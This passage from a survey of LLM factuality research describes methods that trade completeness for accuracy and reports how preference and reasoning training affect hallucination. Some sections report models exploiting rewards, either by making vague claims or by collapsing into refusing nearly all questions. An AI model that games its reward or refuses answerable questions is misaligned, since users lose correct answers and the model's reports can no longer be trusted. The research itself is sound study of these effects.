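The guarantee can fail if new questions differ from the checked ones. It is also only an average. If half of the questions concern famous people and half concern obscure ones, an 80% rate of error-free answers could consist of 95% for the famous and 65% for the obscure, and a user who asks only about obscure people would not be warned. A small set of checked questions adds uncertainty. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their questions at random, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it, the share of error-free answers had a standard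 deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### Asking the model for a level of factuality

A line in the prompt would be a much simpler way to set the balance than a filter that needs its own collection of checked questions. Gong and colleagues write that frontier models do not reliably respond to requests such as "be more factual". Their figures are all for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, so on their own they are weak evidence about leading models. But Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.2, and also found that writing a confidence threshold into the prompt produced no meaningful trade-off. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics had a little more effect on short questions.

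Gong and colleagues therefore train the model to follow the request, an approach they call Factuality-Controlled Generation. They start from the model's own biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 splits each biography into claims, and the Mistral model judges whether each claim is true. They use the probability it gives to the word "True" as its confidence in the claim. They then delete claims, beginning with the least confident, and stop as soon as the share that Wikipedia supports reaches a requested level, so that each training example keeps as much of the biography as possible. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a text. Repeating this for levels from 10% to 100% gives up to ten versions of each biography.

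The next table shows how often biographies of 183 other people reached the requested precision.

| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Original model, request in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained model, request in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Without training, the request made the model slightly worse. At the strictest setting, none of the original model's biographies contained only verified claims. After training, 23.6% did, which is a real change, but more than three quarters still broke the user's limit.

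The scale is also unreliable. A biography in which every claim is verified meets the 90% level too, so a user who wants at least that level would get it at least 23.6% of the time by asking for 100%, but only 12.6% of the time by asking for 90%.

Gong and colleagues also plot factuality against the number of claims in the answer. At equal factuality, the trained model's answers contain at least as many claims as those of the original model with the request in its prompt. The two curves are close over most of the range, and the trained model's advantage is clearest at the strict end. Training therefore does more to make the model follow the user's setting than to improve the trade-off between factuality and the number of claims.

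When no part of a biography could meet the requested level, the procedure produced no training example, so the model never saw a case where the right response was to write nothing. This gap may matter for biographies of little-known people.

### Training in a fixed level of caution

Some methods let the developer set the balance instead, by training a separate model for each level of caution. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) builds its training text from the pretrained model's own answers. A larger model, Llama3-405B, compares each answer with a correct one and marks the errors. In biographies, HALT cuts only the false statements. In mathematics, medicine and coding, it assumes that each step depends on the ones before, so it cuts everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here". To set the level of caution, the developer samples five answers to each question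 and builds the training text from a better or a worse one. A worse answer leaves less text after the cuts, which teaches the model to stop sooner.

The most cautious version of Llama3-70B, trained on all four subjects together, got 87% of its statements and steps right, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. On average, its answers contained only 25% of the correct content that a full answer needs. This appears to be the basis for the abstract's claim that completeness was 53% of the level under standard fine-tuning. Much of the gain therefore came from saying less, but probably not all of it, because in most tests HALT balanced correctness and completeness better than a model trained on answers cut off at random points to the same average length.

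A variant of HALT leaves the doubtful steps in the answer and labels them "Uncertain". The unlabelled steps were about as reliable as in the ordinary version, and the answers were about as complete as after standard fine-tuning. Readers can decide whether to use the doubtful steps, so the variant comes closer to letting the user set the balance than the cautious model does. It was not tested on biographies, where a model could keep adding uncertain statements indefinitely.

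Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, put the level of caution into a reward:

reward = true claims − λ × false claims, where λ = ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is a target accuracy. An answer whose precision equals ρ scores zero, the same as declining to answer. With a target of 50%, a false claim cancels one true claim, and with a target of 90% it cancels nine. This scoring applies the break-even rule for short questions to every claim in a long answer, with ρ as the threshold.

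The training uses no outside sources. The model writes several answers to a question and estimates the probability that each claim is true based on how well the claim agrees with the other answers. It then writes new answers from the claims whose estimated probability is above the target, and repeats the process. Finally, it ranks all the answers and a refusal by estimated reward, and further training makes the model more likely to give the highly ranked ones.

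Piché and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with a target of 50%. The table gives averages over all questions, counting a refusal as zero claims. The numbers of true and false claims can be calculated from the total number of claims and the reward, which at this target is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones.

| Topic and training | Questions declined | True claims | False claims |
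|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original model | 1% | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Biographies, DPO | 52% | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Biographies, online training | 50% | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Historical events, original model | 0% | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Historical events, DPO | 16% | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Historical events, online training | 35% | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Online training on biographies removed more than nine tenths of the false claims and slightly increased the number of true ones. Measured over all questions, this improves the trade-off curve itself rather than just moving the model along it. But half of the people who ask for a biography now get no answer, while the rest get more true claims than before.

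### Sorting the reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can consider a doubtful claim without including it in the answer. *Only Say What You Know* uses this in a method it calls calibration-aware generation, in which the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and builds the answer from the reliable steps. For the training examples, VeriScore checked the claims in each step against search results, and GPT-5 then revised the original answer to remove or soften claims from the unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this revision raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

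The table compares the result with abstention training and with the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards, using average F1@K scores over five benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Abstention | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
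| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Calibration-aware generation beats the better of the two rewards by 3 to 4 points for every model. A further round of training on a larger model's predictions raised Qwen3-4B's score to 66.1 and Qwen3-8B's to 70.6. Abstention training does badly because a refusal discards every correct claim along with the doubtful ones.

The three Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, so the higher scores did not come from padding. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, which may give calibration-aware generation an advantage over Binary RAR. F1@K also doesn't measure whether the shorter answers still contain what people asked for.

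The developers chose the standard for "reliable" before training, so this model has no user setting either. It might be possible to add one, because the labels affect what the model writes. When the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones in the middle of a response, the final answer became longer, and the opposite change made it shorter.

### Giving a vaguer answer instead

Deleting a doubtful claim also removes the part the model did know. For example, a model that is unsure of someone's exact year of birth may still be sure of the decade. People also have to choose between safe estimates and useful ones. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found that people comparing two estimates often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value to a very wide range that contained it.

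Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem allows any way of making an answer less specific, although their own system only deletes claims. Goren and colleagues' method, selective abstraction, can also replace a claim with a vaguer one. The model rates its confidence in each claim. If that confidence is below the threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, for example replacing March 3, 1920 with March 1920, then 1920, then the 1920s. It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold and drops the claim only if none does.

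Comparing this with deletion requires a measure of how much information a vague claim retains. Goren and colleagues base theirs on how many things of the same kind fit the claim:

information = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number in total)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. A model that replaces "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information it would lose by deleting the claim.

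Averaged over the range of information retained, selective abstraction produced a smaller share of unsupported claims than deletion for all five models. The relative reduction was about 21% on biographies and about 13% on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 subjects. The largest reduction, 36%, was for GPT-5.2 on biographies. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found a similar trade-off between factuality and specificity on short questions, and also describes a model trained to adjust how specific its claims are.

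Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tested whether a model can learn to pick the right level of detail without having its answers edited afterwards. They asked four open models when and where well-known people were born and died. Each model answered every question 20 times, and they trained it to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of its replies supported. If the replies gave different dates that all fell in 1879, the model learned to say 1879, and if they had too little in common, it learned to say "I don't know".

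A correct exact date scores 1, an abstention 0 and any error −1. A less precise correct answer scores according to how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years, which gives 0.54 for a year and 0.36 for a decade. Under this rule, a model with full confidence in the year should name the day only if its confidence in the day is above 77%.

The table shows average scores multiplied by 100. "One fixed level" means cutting every answer back to the same level of detail, usually the year or the country. That level was chosen afterwards to give the best result.

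| Model | Dates: original | One fixed level | Trained | Places: original | One fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −74 | 3 | 3 | −34 | −8 | 10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −24 | 15 | 30 | −12 | −4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 29 | 38 | −19 | −8 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3 | 30 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 17 |

The original models are clearly too specific about dates. Cutting Ministral's dates back to the year raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 75%, so more than half of its wrong answers contained the right year. Training did better than a fixed level of detail on dates for the two mid-sized models, and on places for all three smaller models. For Gemma, the largest of the four, a fixed level was better for dates and slightly better for places. Models can therefore be trained to match their level of detail to their confidence, but a simple rule such as "never give more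 than the year" can work better.

### Where deletion and confidence fail

These methods keep or remove claims based on how likely they are to be true, regardless of how much they matter, so they can remove the part of an answer that the user most needs. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 got the middle term wrong when calculating i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. The filter deleted the faulty step and the final result, leaving the user to finish the sum. The remaining steps are still some help with a mathematics problem. In a leaflet for patients, though, the doubtful claim might be the maximum dose, and a reader who never sees it cannot tell that something is missing.

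Omissions harm answers more in some tasks than in others. GPT-5 picked HALT's answers over the original model's in 66% of comparisons on biographies, but in only 42% to 45% on mathematics, medicine and coding, where an answer that breaks off may lack its conclusion. Goren and colleagues report that people and language model judges generally preferred their vaguer answers to the originals, though the strength of this preference varied between models.

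At strict settings, making claims vaguer can leave as little information as deleting them. When gpt-oss-20b wrote about the film director George Cukor, 70% of its claims were unsupported. At a threshold of 98%, the text retained 18% of its information and included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Ellinger and Groh's results show how a scoring rule can favour vague answers. Their rule, applied to questions about other subjects, ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. Under this rule, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

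A strict threshold doesn't ensure that the remaining claims are true. At 98%, a sixth of the claims about Cukor were still unsupported, and at 75% the text still said that he died in August 1993, although he died in January 1983. Qwen3-4B did worse on the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey. It had rated each remaining claim above 95%, but 46% of them were unsupported. A user who chose that setting expecting about one claim in twenty to be wrong would be badly misled.

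Unfamiliar topics are a particular problem because a model can be wrong about them without showing doubt. Piché and colleagues included some invented people and events in their tests, for which the only good response is to decline. Most of their trained models declined, but the Llama 2 models trained with DPO or online training seldom did when asked about invented historical events. Piché and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to make vague claims when unsure, which the reward encourages.

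Agreement between repeated answers can mislead in the same way, since a model may keep repeating the same false association. Ellinger and Groh's training rewards consistent answers whether or not they are true. On questions about other subjects, the trained Gemma was correct more often, but it also answered questions on which it had previously abstained. The original Gemma gave the better response in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these it had abstained where the trained model answered wrongly.

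## Whether preference and reasoning training make answers less factual

Most of the methods described so far take a model that has already gone through ordinary training and try to make its answers more factual. Some researchers suspect that this training causes some of the false claims. Preference training rewards answers that judges like, and a judge may like an answer that contains false claims. Reasoning training, a newer stage, rewards correct solutions to math and programming problems, which does not necessarily make a model more careful about facts such as birthdays or book titles.

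### Why a longer answer can win

A reward model learns from judges' choices between pairs of answers, but not from their reasons. If judges tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers, the reward model will score detail highly, and training a language model with it will make that model's answers more detailed. DPO uses the same kind of pairs, so it can have the same effect.

This would do little harm if judges checked every claim, but they rarely do. Suppose a judge gives an answer 1 point for each claim that seems right and deducts 3 points for each claim found to be false. If the judge checks everything, adding a claim pays only when it is more than 75% likely to be true, as in the break-even rule for short questions. If the judge checks half of the claims and assumes that the rest are right, the threshold drops to 50%. If the judge checks only a quarter, it drops to zero, and adding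 any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected score. In general, with a penalty L and a share q of claims checked, adding a claim pays when its probability p of being true satisfies

p > 1 − 1 / (q × (1 + L))

So even a judge who strongly dislikes errors can teach a model to add guesses.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which standard rewards favoured longer and more detailed answers. The paper suggests that a single score cannot easily represent all the qualities of a good answer, and that factuality is likely to get too little weight.

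### What happened at each stage in FLAME

FLAME's models are long out of date, but the study measured each stage of training separately. Lin, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people, then used DPO on preference pairs. For these pairs, the fine-tuned model scored its own answers on how well they followed the instruction.

The table shows results for biographies of 183 people. The win rate comes from a separate set of 805 general instructions, on which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model with the one trained by ordinary DPO.

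| Model | Win rate | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | – | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own version | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Each stage raised the judge's rating of the model's helpfulness and made its biographies less precise. DPO lengthened the biographies by 22% and the answers to general instructions by 64%. It added a net 3.5 supported and 8.2 unsupported claims per biography, so less than a third of the added claims were supported.

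DPO did less harm to factuality on the other two test sets. On 241 fact-seeking instructions from the general set, it added about six supported and six unsupported claims per answer, and FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. On FAVA, a collection of questions that require knowledge, it added 6.9 supported claims and only 1.0 unsupported claim per answer, but FActScore fell from 54.4 to 52.9. FActScore averages the precision of individual answers, so it can fall even when the totals improve. Preference training made answers fuller and added false or unsupported content on all three sets, but it reduced precision on only two. A likely explanation is that longer answers do the most harm when the model knows little about the subject, as with obscure people.

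One comparison supports the view that the reward causes the extra length. When Lin, Gao and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model with DPO only on pairs chosen for factuality, its biographies became slightly shorter than before DPO. Unsupported claims fell from 26.8 to 23.9, and FActScore rose to 47.1. But this model won only 40.8% of comparisons against the one trained on ordinary preferences, so rewarding factuality alone made answers somewhat less helpful.

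### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Length preference can't explain the first drop in the table, from 53.1 to 44.7, because fine-tuning uses no preferences. Part of the drop may come from the five example biographies, which only the pretrained model had in its prompt. Lin, Gao and colleagues propose another cause, that human answers contain facts the model never learned. They tested this on a smaller model, Llama-2 7B, with two sets of biographies that the model wrote, one with retrieved documents and one without.

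| Llama-2 7B | FActScore |
|---|---|
| No further training, from memory | 39.1 |
| No further training, with retrieved documents | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on its biographies from memory | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents | 35.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, preferring the more factual ones | 41.6 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to those from memory | 23.5 |

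The biographies written with documents were much more factual, yet training on them made the model less factual, slightly with fine-tuning and greatly with DPO. The DPO result is hard to interpret because the preferred and rejected biographies always came from different sources. The model could have learned any difference between them, such as style or the amount of detail, as well as a habit of stating unfamiliar facts.

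The imaginary world of 1,000 birthdays shows how such a habit could arise. Suppose a model can correctly give 800 of the birthdays and is then fine-tuned on the dates for some of the other 200 people. Although these dates are correct, each example pairs a question the model couldn't answer with a confident, specific reply. The model can learn from this to give specific dates for people it has no information about.

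In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on short questions by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that introduced new facts. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to state falsehoods rose linearly. This is causal evidence because the experimenters controlled the share of new facts, and it suggests that the harm depends on how long training continues as well as on the data.

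Work by Kang and colleagues (2025) points to the same tendency. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports their finding that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training examples answered questions that were unfamiliar to it during training. If those examples gave confident details, the model will too, so examples with vaguer answers or abstentions should teach it to be vague or abstain. The same paper describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

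### Treating fact-seeking prompts separately

FLAME addresses both causes, but only for prompts that the fine-tuned model classifies as calling for facts. These include a request for a brief history of coffee, but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

For fine-tuning, the remedy keeps the human answers to prompts that don't call for facts. For fact-seeking prompts, it uses answers the pretrained model wrote after seeing five similar instructions with human answers, so the model learns the form of a good answer without being taught new facts. For DPO, it keeps the ordinary preference pairs and adds a second set for fact-seeking prompts, in which the preferred answer has the larger share of correct claims according to retrieved documents. It drops a pair from this second set if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

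With both changes, the 70B model had a FActScore of 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 after ordinary training. It made 25.9 supported claims per biography instead of 24.6, and 28.5 unsupported ones instead of 35.0. Its FActScore also rose by 6 to 7 points on the other two sets, and its win rate against the ordinary model was 51.2%. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the new one gave a fairly short answer.

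Sorting the prompts mattered. When Lin, Gao and colleagues applied the factuality pairs to all prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, FActScore was slightly higher but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. The remedy didn't undo all of the loss, since the pretrained model with five examples had scored 53.1. These are the published results, and other people may not see the same gains when they repeat the training.

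### Reasoning models write fuller answers with more errors

A reasoning model writes out its steps before answering. Developers often train it on problems whose solutions a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. They may first fine-tune it on examples of long reasoning. Some skip this reward-based training and only fine-tune on reasoning from a stronger model, which is called distillation.

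Before training their own model, Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developers on the six long-answer benchmarks they used later. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
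| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise on all six benchmarks. QwQ-32B partly made up for this with more correct content, so it may have traded precision for informativeness. But DeepSeek-R1 also made fewer supported claims than V3 on every benchmark.

GPT-4o still preferred both reasoning models' answers on average. On the hardest benchmark, QwQ-32B's precision was 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen 2.5, and the two made almost the same number of supported claims. GPT-4o preferred QwQ-32B's answers 75.7% of the time. Those answers may have been better organised or more relevant to the questions, but GPT-4o clearly gave little weight to the additional unsupported claims. Using such judgements as a training reward would make unsupported claims more common.

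### Short questions and the type of training

The pattern is less consistent on short questions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The changes in accuracy depended on how developers had trained the reasoning model.

| Reasoning training | Pairs | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
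|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Distillation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 belongs to the first group. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 28.5%, compared with 23.8% for V3, but its long answers were less precise. A model that guesses more can gain accuracy while making more false statements, so the table can't show whether errors increased. Some of the losses may not be false statements, since Yao and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone tended to get stuck in repetition or give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

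Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached a more negative conclusion. They compared six pairs of models, including the two pairs that Chen and colleagues tested and four distilled models, on three other benchmarks. The reasoning models had clearly higher hallucination rates, meaning a larger share of untruthful answers or, on one benchmark, of wrong judgements about which of two answers was correct.

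Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation based on the right-or-wrong reward. If a model answers correctly with probability p, it gets no learning signal from the other 1 − p of its attempts. The ratio of the signal's standard deviation to its average is √((1 − p) / p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 but about 10 when p is 0.01. Training on hard questions is therefore erratic, and the model has to keep trying varied answers to find the right one. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't push it away from that answer. This explains why training may fail to remove an error better than it explains why errors would become more common.

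All these comparisons are between finished models that differ in several ways. The developers of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 changed the data, the reward and the later stages of training along with the reasoning. Yao and colleagues looked for the closest available counterparts, but for DeepSeek-R1 they had to use the finished V3 model rather than the pretrained one.

### Turning reasoning on and off in one model

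Some models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning while keeping a model's knowledge and training constant. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used three such models and found that reasoning helped all of them recall facts, even for simple questions that need no intermediate steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of questions correctly on a cleaned version of SimpleQA without reasoning and 27.9% with it.

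Much of this gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still 26.2%. The additional text seems to give the model more computation before it answers. Listing related facts also helps. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but the right one after it listed the earlier kings.

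Recalled facts can also be false. On the same questions, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of this gap. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. But they observed the false facts rather than inserting them, so the comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

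*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found a similar benefit in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not state directly. So if reasoning-trained models are less factual, reasoning itself is unlikely to be the main cause, at least for questions whose answers they have stored.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models unanswerable questions about invented terms and events, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. They conclude that reasoning models do worse, but they did not compare matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, and Gemma 3 12B, which they class as non-reasoning, hallucinated more than either of the two reasoning models they tested. When asked what invented terms meant, GPT-OSS-20B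 made something up less often with more reasoning, 55% of the time at low effort and 41% at medium effort. These figures leave out replies that ran too long to finish, which became common at higher effort, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tests how often more recent models hallucinate when answering questions about a small simulated grid world, rather than about facts recalled from training. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and at its high reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting, mostly because of questions about cause and effect.

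### Lost refusals

The best evidence that reasoning training itself can do harm concerns abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models, each on about 40,000 competition math problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. Before and after training, they tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a key number missing.

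All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. A good explanation is that the reward never favours abstaining, much like the right-or-wrong tests that encourage guessing.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model then declined 85% of the word problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% after training on only the ordinary problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on one competition. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

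This experiment changed one part of the training and kept the starting models the same, so it shows that the choice of problems and rewards can remove or restore abstention. It doesn't show that the models learned to recognize what they know, because the answerable test questions were all mathematical. The test wouldn't have detected a model that had started to decline nearly every factual question.

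Not every right-or-wrong reward seems to cause this harm, either. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports the share of fabricated claims in the reasoning of one family of chemistry models at different stages of training. The share was 34.7% in the original model, 22.1% after fine-tuning and 22.6% after reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Adding a check of the claims to the reward reduced it to 4.3%. Rewarding answers alone made little difference here, though the result may not hold beyond this one family of specialised models.

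### An experiment that could settle it

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources on this question. None showed that a single change both improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions. To meet their standard, a source had to show a gain in reasoning and a loss in factuality, each larger than a margin chosen in advance, with enough data to rule out chance. They stress that the lack of such evidence leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless.

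Yu and colleagues propose testing the effect of rewards by starting several training runs from the same model and randomly assigning a reward to each. The data, the amount of training and the tests would stay the same, and each reward would be used in several runs because results vary by chance. The rewards could include the usual right-or-wrong reward, one that gives some credit for abstaining, and one that also checks claims.

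A similar experiment could test preference training. Two groups of judges would compare the same pairs of answers, but only one group would check every claim before choosing. If the model trained on the unchecked judgements wrote longer and less precise answers than the model trained on the checked ones, the missing checks would be the cause, since nothing else would differ.

Either experiment would have to measure coverage and risk on short questions, and precision on long answers with a similar number of claims. These measurements would show whether training had only moved a model along its trade-off curve, in which case asking for shorter answers might reverse the change, or had lowered the whole curve, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek-R1.

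## Whether the gains from factuality training hold up

The teams that designed these methods also measured most of the gains described so far. Each team chose its own starting model, test questions and way of checking claims, so their results don't show which method works best or whether the methods would work for anyone else. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these methods. They first repeated each one as closely as they could in its original setup, then applied all five to the same model and compared the results on the same questions.

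- FLAME is the combination of fine-tuning and DPO described in the previous section.
- Huang and Chen's *FactAlign* (2024) labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, depending on how factual they are, and trains the model towards the desirable ones.
- Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train reasoning models on short questions. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, but a wrong answer can earn back up to 1 point if Wikipedia supports the facts in the reasoning.
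- FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the three-part reward from Meta.
- Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, have a model answer each training question six times, estimate from the replies whether it knows the answer, and add that estimate to the prompt. They then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, and a second model corrects the output using retrieved passages.

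### Each method in its original setup

None of the five reproduced in full. The table compares the main published results with those of the re-run.

| Method | Measure | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | FActScore on biographies, compared with ordinary DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
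| KnowRL | SimpleQA, share of attempts correct, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Correct answers to questions classed as known, gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues retrained all four of FLAME's 70B models. Ordinary DPO lowered the FActScore of biographies from 53.9 to 51.6, which supports the earlier finding that ordinary preference training can reduce factuality. FLAME scored 54.2, but its answers were clearly less helpful than the ordinary model's, whereas the original paper had found no loss of helpfulness. The original reward models were never released and the original judge is no longer available, so the substitutes may explain part of this difference.

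FactAlign produced the clearest positive result. On 190 prompts, the released model made more supported claims per answer than its starting model (32.4 compared with 30.5) and fewer unsupported claims (12.0 compared with 14.7). It was therefore more informative and more factual, and its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher. The gain was similar when Amatya and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia instead of the web. Their own training run failed, but it used a smaller model and left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. Huang and Chen had also found no gain without those data.

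The KnowRL result reproduced too, but the score leaves out refusals, so it rose even though the trained model gave fewer correct answers. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the original model attempted 449 and got 9 right, or 2.0%. The trained model attempted 35 and got 2 right, or 5.7%.

The current version of the KnowRL paper reports refusals. With the same starting model, training reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78.0% to 57.7% of all questions and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share answered correctly stayed at about 1.7%. That is better than losing correct answers, but weak evidence that the model learned which questions to refuse. Because the model answered so few questions correctly, refusing the same number of extra questions at random would have lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

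Retraining KnowRL often went wrong. Four runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the training questions. Two of them used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, and the other two skipped the initial supervised training. The reward favours refusing unless an answer is likely to be right. If an answer has a probability p of being right and earns no partial credit, its expected reward is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which exceeds the 1 point for refusing only when p is above two thirds. Even with the maximum partial credit for the reasoning, p has to be above one half. A run with the paper's settings avoided mass refusal, but its reward levelled off at −0.64 instead of about −0.1.

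Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and predicted beforehand that the gains would be far smaller than published. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general fact-seeking instructions, and the number of supported claims fell on both.

The FAITH re-run left out the final correction step and trained for about a fifth of one pass through the training questions. The model almost never refused to answer, although it classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown. The published reward formula may explain this. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds a number between −2 and 2 that depends only on whether the model seems able to answer the question. That number is the same for a given question whatever the model replies, so it can't make refusing score higher than a wrong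 answer.

### One model and one benchmark

To compare the methods on the same model, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They then tested the resulting models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA, about 490 biographies and 250 fact-seeking instructions.

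| Model | SimpleQA: correct | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

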